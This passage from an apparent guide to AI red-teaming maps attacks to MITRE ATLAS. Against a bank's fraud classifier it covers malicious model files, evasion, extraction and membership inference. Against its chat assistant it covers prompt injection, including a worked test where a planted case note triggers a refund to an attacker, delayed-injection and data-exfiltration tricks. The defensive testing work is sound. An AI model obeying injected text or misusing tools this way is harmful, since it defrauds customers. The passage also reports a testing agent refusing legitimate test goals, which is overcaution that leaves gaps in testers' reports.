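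Changing the file format doesn't help with models that need custom code. A new architecture may include steps that the standard library lacks, so its developers publish Python files alongside the weights. Users run those files by setting an option such as `trust_remote_code`, which gives the code the same rights on the computer as any other program they start. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five model-sharing platforms. They reported widespread reliance on unsafe defaults, uneven enforcement between platforms, and confusion among developers about what the option permits.

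Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a public security database. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent) in 5,040 repositories. This count somewhat overstates the danger, because a flag does not prove malice and the most frequently referenced model was one of Hugging Face's own test files. The second most referenced was a sentiment classifier, with 594 references in 449 repositories. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors. The other 20 may not contain the suspect code, because training software normally writes a new file when it saves a model. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the weakness may have spread.

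Their second result is more relevant to testing. They analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, for recurring ways of loading the flagged models. They saw no check on where the model came from, or any attempt to clean it, in any of the patterns, and some developers had explicitly allowed remote code. A company might make such checks elsewhere, such as when copying a model into an internal registry, and this method would not detect them. Open-source projects may also be less careful than banks. The study is a good reason to test how a company loads its models, but it does not estimate how many companies have loaded a malicious one.

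The relevant ATLAS entries are Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) and Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), both rated Realized. The testers need permission to upload to a copy of the registry and a way to observe the machines that read from it. They prepare a model file with a marker, which is harmless code that records that it ran, and submit it by the route that an insider or an outside supplier would use. Then they look for the marker everywhere the file goes, including evaluation jobs, format converters and engineers' laptops, which may open the file before the production server does. The model does not have to work, because MITRE warns that attackers may hide code in corrupt files, where it can run before the loading program reports an error.

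A marker that runs is a finding, and its severity depends on the account it ran under. Code in an isolated container with no network connection can do little, but the same code on a server that holds database passwords could expose every customer. If the marker doesn't run, the testers should find out why. A loader that refuses pickle files is a stronger defence than a scanner that happened to recognise the marker, since scanners miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones.

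Some unsafe model files contain no malware. In July 2026, MITRE added an entry for changes to the logic that assembles a language model's prompt (AML.T0018.003). The GGUF file format can store this logic with the weights, so an attacker can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights or exploiting a software flaw. A scan for executable code could miss the change. The tester has to compare the file's prompt template and settings with the original publisher's, which is possible only if someone has kept a trustworthy copy.

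### Registries, notebooks and experiment trackers

Engineers build models with shared services that include the model registry, notebooks and experiment trackers. A notebook is a document for writing and running code in a web browser, and an experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training run. MITRE names all three as possible targets in its description of Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading from one system to another. An attacker who controls a notebook may be able to read training data and use the engineer's passwords, and an attacker who can overwrite a model in the registry does not need to poison its training data.

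Most tests of these services are ordinary infrastructure penetration tests. Testers look for services open to the internet, missing or default passwords, access keys left in a notebook's saved output, and accounts with excessive rights. They check whether someone with read-only access can replace a model and whether a training job can connect to production systems. The ATLAS data lists an ATT&CK equivalent for the first five tests in this table but not for the last three.

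| Test | ATLAS entry | ATT&CK equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the model registry with a leaked key | Valid Accounts, AML.T0012 | T1078 |
| Exploit a flaw in an experiment tracker open to the internet | Exploit Public-Facing Application, AML.T0049 | T1190 |
| Run system commands from a notebook | Command and Scripting Interpreter, AML.T0050 | T1059 |
| Search a shared wiki for the pipeline's passwords | Data from Information Repositories, AML.T0036 | T1213 |
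| Copy access keys from a training server's disk | Data from Local System, AML.T0037 | T1005 |
| Load a model file that contains code | Unsafe AI Artifacts, AML.T0011.000 | None |
| Retrain on false labels | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 | None |
| Alter a fraudulent payment until it passes | Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 | None |

A good network tester can do the first five without knowing any machine learning. The client may already have recent results for them, but should check that those tests covered the data science team's servers, which general network tests sometimes leave out. The division is likely to shift, because MITRE added AI-focused techniques to the Enterprise section of ATT&CK in version 20, released on 13 October 2026.

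There is only patchy evidence on how often these services are weak. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and Darji, 2025) reports that configuration problems were among the most common bugs in a large set of notebooks from two platforms, followed by incorrect use of programming interfaces. This supports checking configurations early, but many such bugs only stop the code from working, so the result does not show how many notebooks an attacker could enter. ATLAS also cites a real compromise of the underlying software, in which PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a malicious package between 25 and 30 December 2022. A tester can check for this kind of exposure by seeing whether the training environment installs exact, approved versions of its packages or just the latest ones available.

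### Evasion within stated limits

The last stage is the prediction service, where the attacker changes the input instead of the model. In evasion (AML.T0015), the change makes the model misclassify the input. The usual example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at most card payments, so a test of the bank's model needs a different limit on what can be changed. A fraudster can choose the amount, the time and the merchant but can't change how long the cardholder has had the account, and the altered payment still has to make money. Many ready-made attacks adjust every number in the input freely, which suits images but can produce impossible payment records. A success rate based on such records doesn't measure how often a real fraudster would succeed.

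Testers measure the attack success rate within a stated limit on changes to the input and a stated query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may query the model. They should start with fraud cases that the classifier detects. Cases it already misses are a performance problem, and including them would inflate the success rate.

The figures in this example are invented. The testers take 200 past frauds that the bank's classifier stops. In each attempt, they may change the time and merchant of one payment and lower its amount by up to 5 per cent in one version of the test and up to 20 per cent in another. They allow themselves 1,000 queries per attempt when they have full access to a private copy of the classifier. When they act as an ordinary customer, they get only five, because the bank blocks a card after five refused payments. In that role, they see only whether the payment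 went through.

| Access | Queries per attempt | Largest cut in amount | Frauds that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, on a copy | 1,000 | 20% | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| Full, on a copy | 1,000 | 5% | 46 of 200 | 23% |
| Ordinary customer | 5 | 20% | 38 of 200 | 19% |
| Ordinary customer | 5 | 5% | 10 of 200 | 5% |

A report could truthfully give the evasion success rate against this classifier as 62 per cent or 5 per cent. The 19 per cent figure is probably the most useful to the bank, since a fraudster would accept a fifth less money to get a payment through. If the 38 payments averaged £250, they would be worth £9,500. Suppose 30 of them passed because the testers had moved the amount just below a round number. That pattern is the finding, because engineers can reproduce it and fix it. After the fix, the testers should also count how many legitimate payments the classifier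 now holds back, because a classifier could stop every evasion by refusing every payment.

The customer's result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A criminal group with hundreds of stolen cards can make far more than five queries in total and apply what it learns on one card to the next. It can also practise on a stand-in for the target model. In an exercise that ATLAS dates to 2020, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used a published paper and a similar dataset to build a stand-in for their own detector of malicious web traffic. They then adjusted their samples until the detector missed them. The exercise shows that the approach can work, but the ATLAS summary gives no success rate.

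### Model extraction and agreement

An attacker who trains a copy of a model from its answers (AML.T0024.002) may want to avoid paying for each query, or to develop evasions on the copy in private. ATLAS lists the second purpose separately as Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001), although the procedure is the same.

Testers measure success by agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. This differs from accuracy, because a faithful copy also repeats the original's mistakes. The inputs must be ones the copy has not seen in training, and their mix can strongly affect the result. If a fraud classifier holds back 1 per cent of payments, a useless copy that lets everything through agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for the payments the original holds back and for those it passes. They also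 need a baseline, such as a model trained on the data the attacker already had, to show how much the queries added.

There is no standard for how closely a copy must agree with the original model for the model to count as stolen, so the client and the testers have to set a threshold in advance that fits the attacker's purpose. If the purpose is evasion, they can instead count how many altered payments developed on the copy also pass the original. The result should also include the number of queries and their cost. A customer of the bank would have to make a real payment for every answer, whereas an employee with access to the scoring service could collect thousands of exact scores in an afternoon. MITRE recommends returning less detail, for instance by withholding or rounding the scores. The testers can check how much this helps by repeating the extraction with exact scores, rounded scores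 and decisions alone.

As with poisoning, a failed attempt to copy a model is hard to interpret. The model may be difficult to copy, or the testers may have chosen their inputs badly or stopped too soon.

### Membership inference at a low false-positive rate

Membership inference (AML.T0024.000) tries to identify which records a model was trained on. It exploits the fact that models often give more confident answers on those records. Some attacks look only at the confidence scores. Others train stand-in models with and without certain records to learn how the outputs differ. Testers need a set of training records, a set of similar records that were not in the training data, and the kind of output an attacker would see.

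Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. In another invented example, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, one attack correctly flags 6,000 members but also wrongly flags 4,000 non-members. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, and 40 per cent of the people it flags were not in the data. A second attack flags only 500 members and 10 non-members, and treats everyone else as a non-member. Its accuracy is just over 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, but 98 per cent of the people it flags were in the data, which makes it the greater threat to those 500 members.

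Testers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags as members, and report the true-positive rate at that setting, the share of members it correctly flags. The second attack has a true-positive rate of 5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Measuring a false-positive rate this low requires a large test, because 0.1 per cent of 1,000 non-members is a single error. Even 0.1 per cent may be too high if members are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 payments were in the training set, the same attack would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 99, so about two-thirds of the flagged payments would be non-members.

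Investigated payments make up so much of the bank's training set that members already look more suspicious than non-members. An attack that simply picked the payments with high fraud scores would do well even if the classifier had memorised nothing. To test for memorisation, the testers can retrain a copy of the classifier without a random half of the investigated payments and see whether the attack can tell the two halves apart. If it can, the training itself is leaking information. Otherwise, an attacker may still be able to infer from the scores that a payment was investigated. The bank might want to hide that too, but engineers would have to do so by restricting access to the scores.

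### What a chat-only test leaves untouched

A test run only through the bank's chat window would not reach the fraud classifier, its labels or its registry. Such a test would also miss problems at a company that trains or hosts its own language model, though this is less obvious. Testers might notice odd answers from a poisoned model if they happened to type the trigger, but they could not tell who had changed the data or whether it could happen again. They would also be too late to observe what an unsafe model file does, because the server loads the file and runs any code inside it before anyone types a message.

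The tools that testers use may encourage the same omission. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), in *BLACKICE*, describe a free toolkit from the software company Databricks that bundles 14 programs for AI red teaming. It includes CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for evasion, and Fickling for inspecting pickle files. Kaplan and colleagues map the toolkit's abilities to ATLAS in six groups. Four concern language models, one covers evasion, and one covers scanning model files and other supply-chain artefacts. The mapping omits training-data poisoning, model extraction and membership inference. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has attacks of all three kinds, so a skilled tester could still run them, but someone who planned a test from the mapping alone would leave them out.

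In ATLAS, Training Data Poisoning and Unsafe AI Artifacts have both the Generative AI and Predictive AI platform labels, so they can legitimately appear in the plan for a chatbot. Whether the testers really covered them depends on the testers' access rather than on these labels, because both tests require an account somewhere in the pipeline.

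## Testing LLM applications and agents

A chatbot can fail in two ways. The model may produce harmful text, such as an insult or instructions for a crime, or the system around it may take an action it should not, such as opening a refund ticket on the wrong customer's account. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a guide from the security consultancy NVISO, makes much the same distinction between content-based and security-oriented red teaming.

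Testers need different evidence for bad answers and wrong actions. Someone has to read an answer to judge how bad it is, whereas an action leaves a record in a database or log. The reply alone can mislead testers, because it may mention a ticket that was never opened or omit one that was. The bank can fix bad answers by filtering them or asking the model's provider to retrain the model, but a wrongly opened ticket usually means there is a fault in the bank's own code. Some cases fall in between. If the assistant repeats a false phone number for the bank's fraud team, it has only produced text, but a customer who calls the number may reach a criminal.

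### Mapping inputs, data sources and tools

The testers start with the inventory from the scoping stage and trace every route by which text reaches the model. For the bank's assistant, these are the system prompt, the customer's messages, the document store, and the results that the tools return. The inventory already records who can write to each part, so the testers add whose session the model reads the text in. A customer's messages appear only in that customer's session, but the assistant may retrieve a case note that quotes one customer's complaint while another customer is logged in.

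The testers also note what each tool can change. Attackers do this mapping too, and ATLAS lists it as Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084). According to MITRE, one method is to ask the agent which tools it has. Testers can do the same and compare the answer with the code, since a model may leave tools out or invent them.

### Choosing a technique

Testers can often choose a technique directly from a map like this. In an exercise at BUBT, a Bangladeshi university, a team looked for the ATLAS tactics that apply to a system that takes in outside content and acts on it. They chose indirect prompt injection and built a small document-reading assistant on a local model, with no real user data, so they could repeat the attack safely. A disposable copy is good for learning a technique, but another model may respond differently, so the bank's copy should have the same model, system prompt and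 tools as the live assistant.

The main classes of attack on LLM applications leave different evidence:

| Class | ATLAS entries | Evidence of success at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | AML.T0051.000 | A customer's own messages make a tool exceed that customer's rights |
| Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.001 | Text in a case note changes what the assistant does in another customer's session |
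| System-prompt leakage | AML.T0056 | A random marker from the system prompt appears in a reply |
| Data leakage | AML.T0057 | A marker from one fictional customer's record reaches someone else |
| Poisoned retrieval content | AML.T0070, AML.T0099 | The assistant repeats a false fact from a planted document |
| Tool misuse | AML.T0053, AML.T0086, AML.T0101 | A tool's log shows an action that the customer did not request |
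| Credential theft | AML.T0082, AML.T0083, AML.T0098 | A planted fake password appears in a reply, or someone tries to use it |
| Persistence in agent context | AML.T0080.000, AML.T0080.001 | The assistant still behaves differently after the attacker has left |

In direct injection, the attacker is also the user, so testers ask whether the attack gives that person anything they didn't already have. A customer gains very little by making the assistant swear in a private chat, but a lot by making it look up a stranger's account. Direct injection often overlaps with LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), and a jailbreak deserves a higher severity rating if it leads to a tool call as well as a rude or dangerous answer.

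Markers help testers confirm that a system prompt has leaked, because a model can invent a convincing one. If the testers add a long random string to the real prompt, the model has almost no chance of guessing it. Searching replies for the string misses paraphrases, so someone still has to compare suspicious replies with the original text. A leak is most serious when the prompt contains something an attacker can use, such as a password or the refund amount that triggers a closer review.

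Data can also leave without appearing in the chat. In LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), the model's reply includes an image whose web address contains private data. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server without the customer clicking anything. Testers therefore run their own server and check its logs for the marker.

The false phone number for the fraud team is an example of poisoned retrieval content. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) among 19 techniques that MITRE added in spring 2025. If the planted document contains instructions, the attack is also an indirect injection. The document may instead contain only false information, which is harder to filter because it doesn't look like a command, and an assistant that repeats it is working as its developers intended.

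MITRE notes that an agent may have access to tools and data that its users can't reach directly. An attacker can use an email tool to send data out (AML.T0086) or a file tool to destroy it (AML.T0101), and MITRE rates both techniques as Realized. Attackers may also find passwords in documents that someone added to the retrieval store by mistake (AML.T0082), in the agent's configuration (AML.T0083), or in a code repository or mailbox that a tool can search (AML.T0098). Testers can plant fake passwords that give no access but trigger an alert if anyone tries them.

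To test persistence, testers plant an instruction in one session, then start a new session and ask an ordinary question. They then delete the stored memory and ask again. The bank's inventory lists no memory across sessions, so its testers can skip this test (AML.T0080.000). But an instruction can also persist within one long conversation (AML.T0080.001), and in a shared channel, one person's message can change how the agent responds to everyone else.

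Some attacks are designed to take effect after a delay. An agent may block certain tools during any turn in which it has read untrusted text, but an attacker can get around this by telling the model to wait until the user's next message before acting (AML.T0094). A tester who stops after one reply would miss the attack. MITRE also warns that chat windows often don't show an injected prompt while the conversation is still open, so screenshots are poor evidence and testers need the server's record of the conversation.

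*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, finds that ATLAS's entries for language models and agents mostly describe where an attack enters or what it achieves. Only three named techniques and a list of strategies under LLM Jailbreak describe how an attacker constructs the text. Testers should therefore record the wordings, languages and formats they use, because the ATLAS identifier alone isn't enough to repeat a test.

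### Testing a hidden instruction in a case note

To test the refund attack that the bank most fears, the testers create two fictional customers on a copy of the system. Customer A, the attacker, submits a complaint that contains an instruction for the assistant. A support case note quotes the complaint, and the document store indexes the note. Customer B, the victim, later logs in and asks an ordinary question about refunds. If the assistant retrieves the note and follows the instruction, it opens a ticket that pays B's money to A.

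The testers define success as a pending refund ticket on B's account that B did not request and that names A's account as the payee. Anyone with access to the ticket database can check this. A goal such as "manipulate the assistant" would be too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether an odd reply counted. The test stops at the pending ticket because an employee has to approve each refund. A separate test could check whether that employee would notice the wrong payee.

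B's questions should resemble those of real customers. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, use a banking chatbot to argue that success rates can mislead when the test prompts don't fit the application's subject. That is especially true here, because an unrelated question might never retrieve the note, and the model would then seem safe without having been exposed to the attack.

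Before the attack, the testers run the same questions with a harmless case note. If tickets to A's account still appear, the copy is faulty. They then attempt the attack 50 times, using several versions of the instruction and several questions, and reset the documents, tickets and conversation each time. For every attempt, they log whether the store returned the note, whether the model called the refund tool, and whether a ticket appeared.

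Suppose the store returns the note in 40 of the 50 attempts. The grader, a simple rule that searches the ticket database, flags 12. The tool's log shows only 10 calls, so a tester examines all 12 tickets by hand. Two are left over from the previous attempt because the reset failed. The other 10 are genuine, and a second tester reproduces the attack on a fresh copy.

The attack success rate is therefore 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Among the attempts in which the model received the note, the rate is 25 per cent. Both figures are useful because an attacker who submitted many complaints on different subjects might get one retrieved more often, which would move the overall rate towards 25 per cent.

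### Tracing the root cause

At least three parts of the system contributed to this attack. The document store accepted an outsider's text alongside the bank's own policies, the model followed that text, and the refund tool accepted a payee unrelated to the logged-in customer. The testers can separate these causes by changing one part at a time.

They test the tool first by sending the same ticket request from B's session straight to the bank's server, bypassing the model. If the server accepts it, the bank has found a missing authorisation check, which any future attack that manipulates the model could also exploit. The bank's engineers can add a server rule that allows refunds only to the customer's own account.

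NVISO built a demonstration chatbot with this kind of fault. It had tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email, all of which returned invented data. Ordinary users had permission to use only the weather tool. The application gave the model each user's role and permissions but had no code to enforce them, so a user could prompt the model into calling the other tools.

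After the fix, the bank's testers repeat all 50 attempts. If the model still calls the refund tool but the server refuses every request, the engineers have blocked the refund attack. But the model still follows instructions from strangers, which could make it give customers false advice. The testers should report this weakness separately, with its own severity rating. The bank could reduce it by keeping raw complaints out of the document store, or by letting the assistant retrieve only notes about the logged-in customer.

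### What PyRIT, garak and promptfoo automate

Testers can type the first few attempts themselves, but automation soon becomes worthwhile. In most tools, a program or a language model writes an attack prompt, the tool sends it to the target, and a grader scores the response. Some tools then revise the prompt and try again.

PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, supports multi-turn conversations and attacks in text, images, audio and video. Its converters rewrite a prompt, for example by translating or encoding it, and its scorers grade the responses. Garak, from NVIDIA, works more like a vulnerability scanner. Its probes cover dozens of categories, including prompt injection, bias and false statements, and its detectors analyse the answers. With promptfoo, the tester writes a configuration file and chooses plugins, which generate attacks on particular weaknesses, and strategies, which determine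 how the tool delivers those attacks.

People still have to decide what to test and connect the tool to the target. No ready-made set of prompts can account for details specific to the bank, such as that its complaint form feeds its document store, or that a ticket naming the wrong payee matters more than a rude reply. Testers also have to set up the two customers, plant the note and write the rule that searches the ticket database. The tool can then try hundreds of wordings overnight.

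People also need to check the grading. NVISO ran promptfoo's access-control tests on its demonstration chatbot, and the tool reported that 93.33 per cent of the cases had passed. A manual review found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66 per cent. These percentages fit a run of only 15 cases, with one successful attack counted before the review and two after it. When NVISO added a strategy that refines each prompt over several tries, the pass rate fell to 73.3 per cent, which would be four successful attacks out of 15. The strategy may well have made the attacks more effective, but a difference of two cases could also be chance.

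NVISO's guide prints one of the breaks in full. The grader marked it as a break because the reply was presented as containing a confidential file of airline contract rates, but the text that followed was a general list of travel-booking procedures. Only a log of tool calls could show whether the model had used the document tool or made up a plausible file.

The manual work can also be hard on testers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, where people spend their days identifying harmful material, and argues that automation should support human judgment and protect testers' well-being. A grader that sorts thousands of responses could spare testers from reading the worst of them, as long as they still check a sample.

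### An agent that runs the tests

The security company Dreadnode has automated more of the process. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an AI agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses the attacks, writes and runs the program, and assembles the results. They argue that existing tools make testers spend too much time writing code. Dheekonda co-created PyRIT and knows the older tools well, but he and his co-authors also have a product to promote.

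In a case study published in May 2026, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. It used three types of attack. One starts a conversation innocently and gradually becomes more harmful, while the other two use a second model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and drop the versions that aren't working. The agent ran these attacks both undisguised and with four ways of disguising the request. It completed 674 attacks, involving 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code for the test.

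The paper reports an attack success rate of 85 per cent. But it also counts 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so only 59.5 per cent of attacks fully succeeded. The 85 per cent figure matches the 573 results that the platform recorded as "findings". Of these, 421 had a severity of medium or above, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 had low severity, so the 85 per cent probably includes responses that the outcome count treats as refusals. A client would reasonably expect a success rate to exclude those.

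The paper gives success rates of 100, 100 and 96 per cent for the three types of attack. These can't average to 85 per cent, so they must have a different denominator from that figure. They may be the share of goals on which an attack worked at least once.

All 68 goals concern the text a model produces. The test did not involve a client's documents, customer accounts or tools, so the bank couldn't learn from its results whether a case note can trigger a refund. The case study ran 674 attacks, but its results carry only two ATLAS labels, for direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. The agent adds such labels automatically, and someone should check them. The paper lists AML.T0049 as Supply Chain Compromise, but in MITRE's data that identifier belongs to Exploit Public-Facing Application.

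Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The case study also used only a small part of the framework, which has more than 45 types of attack and 450 ways of altering a prompt. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a comprehensive assessment takes days. They measured only the "hours" in their subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, because they did not compare the agent with expert testers.

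The agent running the tests can also limit them. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the orchestrating agent sometimes refused to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model judged the goal harmful. The team therefore used a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi as both attacker and judge. Such refusals could leave a gap in a report, because a category with no successful attacks looks the same whether the target resisted them or the agent never sent any. Clients should therefore ask for a list of the goals the agent declined to test. Dheekonda also said that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, and new kinds of attack.

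### Manual and automated attempts on public challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Dreadnode study, compared people with automation, though not under controlled conditions. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 public challenges hosted by Dreadnode between February 2024 and March 2025. Users tried to extract protected information from a language model or otherwise manipulate it, and could type into a chat window or send prompts with a program. The platform confirmed each success with a digitally signed token, which is much stronger evidence than a model's rating of an answer as harmful.

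Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. These figures cover a user's whole effort on a challenge, which could involve thousands of prompts. Fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. The 69.5 per cent can't be compared with the 85 per cent for Llama Scout, because the targets and units differ and the Llama Scout figure is based on a weaker test of success.

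The gap between the two groups probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may already have been more skilled or more determined. The labelling adds to the overstatement. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions with a mix of rules, a trained classifier and language models. Their rules labelled any session of 10 or fewer requests as manual and any session of more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who tried a few prompts out of curiosity and left would therefore count as a manual failure.

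The automated group contained 347 combinations of user and challenge, about 5 per cent of the total, and in 187 of these the user had also worked by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for purely automated ones. Manual work may not have caused the difference, since users may have switched methods after getting stuck on a hard challenge. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster.

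Dheekonda and colleagues cite this study as a reason to build testing agents. The study supports using automation to search through many variations, but its evidence comes from people who used programs, not from agents that planned their own tests. At the bank, a tester could find the route through the case notes, confirm by hand that it works, and then use a program to vary the wording.

### MITRE's emulation playbooks

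Tools such as garak supply prompts, while MITRE's playbooks for attacks on chatbots use threat emulation, which reproduces the steps of an attack in a working environment. Cunningham and Dotter say the code uses Ansible, a program that carries out a written list of setup and operating steps on one or more computers. Testers can choose the model, so they could run the same scenario on several models or repeat it when a provider replaces one. MITRE plans to publish the first code on the ATLAS project's GitHub page and to continue the work in the 2026 phase of Secure AI, its joint project with industry.

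A playbook that attacked a standard chatbot would show how the model responds to a known scenario, but the refund attack also depends on the bank's document store and the missing check on its server. The testers would therefore need to connect the playbook to a copy of the bank's system and add their own check of the ticket database.

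## Measuring attack success over repeated attempts

The attack success rate is successful attempts divided by all attempts, under a stated definition of success. The bank's testers have already produced two rates for their planted case note, 20 per cent of all attempts and 25 per cent of those in which the assistant retrieved it. Other measurement choices can change the rate much more.

### What changes the rate

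Suppose the testers set themselves ten goals, such as opening a refund ticket on a stranger's account or reading a stranger's balance, and make ten attempts at each. They succeed six times at each of two goals, twice at a third, once at a fourth and never at the other six. These invented results support at least four rates:

| What counts as a success | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt that works | 15 of 100 attempts | 15% |
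| A goal reached in at least one of its ten attempts | 4 of 10 goals | 40% |
| A goal reached in more than half of its attempts | 2 of 10 goals | 20% |
| A goal reached in all ten attempts | 0 of 10 goals | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The 15 per cent is the share of single attempts that work, while the 40 per cent better describes the success of an attacker who can keep trying. If a report gives only "the attack success rate", it could be referring to any of the four.

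The success rate also depends on which goals are counted. If the testers had left out the six goals they never reached, the same 15 successes would have come from 40 attempts, a rate of 38 per cent. The definition of success also affects the rate, because a count of replies that mention a ticket may differ from a count of tickets in the database.

The model's version and settings also affect the success rate. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a seed is the number that starts the random sequence. Between two tests, the bank's provider may change the model, or an engineer may change the temperature, without the change being visible in the chat window.

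### Variation from run to run

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much results vary when only the temperature and seed change. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received different labels in different runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, the label changed for 5 to 12 per cent of requests. Larsen attributes this partly to the way graphics processors round numbers and partly to inconsistent labelling.

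For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the overall verdict from repeated sampling 92.5 per cent of the time. The model consistently refused most of the requests, which raised this average. The disagreements were concentrated in borderline requests, so a single response is less reliable for those. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. He used small models and plain requests with no attack technique, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many attempts the bank needs.

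In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four published attacks against five models. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the grader had to return the same verdict ten times instead of once, and the grader's randomness accounted for the whole drop. They used only ten prompts, and one changed result could move a rate by ten points, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

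### How many attempts are enough

Three successes in 20 attempts give a rate of 15 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different. A Wilson interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 95 per cent confidence, it contains every rate *p* for which

(0.15 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 20

This gives about 5 to 36 per cent. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval narrows to 9 to 23 per cent with 15 successes in 100 attempts, and to 12 to 19 per cent with 60 in 400. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts.

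If an attack fails in all 20 attempts, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 14 per cent, not that it is zero. An attack with a true rate of *p* fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent.

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the attack's success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 attempts without a success put the limit at 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes almost 3,000. Kaur works at the research lab of a security vendor, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It supports placing a fair amount of trust in tests for common failures but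 being sceptical of tests for rare ones, since few clients will pay for thousands of attempts at every goal.

### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds 15 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 80 per cent of the time. The single-attempt rate is uncertain, and across its interval of 5 to 36 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts ranges from about 40 to 99 per cent.

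In the example with ten goals, the testers also succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts, but they reached only 40 per cent of the goals after ten attempts at each. The formula gives 80 per cent because it applies the same success rate to every goal, whereas the assistant resisted every attempt on six of the ten. When goals differ in difficulty, using the average rate in the formula overstates how many goals an attacker will reach.

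Testers can avoid this error by working from the results for each goal. To estimate the success rate at five attempts, they calculate the chance that five attempts picked at random from each goal's ten include at least one success, then average those chances over the goals. Here this method gives 33 per cent, while the simple formula gives 56 per cent.

A test by the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, fits the same pattern. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate of attacks on AI agents rose from 57 to 80 per cent when the institute repeated them. If every task had been equally vulnerable, just two independent attempts would have given 82 per cent, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. NIST advises testers to look at the results for individual tasks as well as the average.

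In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modeled these differences by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across goals. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the share of goals reached within 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The prediction holds only for the same attack, model, grader and mix of goals.

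They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. If a report ranks attacks by single attempts, the bank may therefore fix the wrong weakness first.

### Attempts that depend on each other

Attempts at the same goal may not be independent either. Suppose the testers' 50 attempts with the case note used five wordings, ten times each. If all ten successes came from one wording, that wording worked every time and the other four never did. This is very different from a 20 per cent chance on each attempt, because an attacker who finds that wording will probably succeed on the first try.

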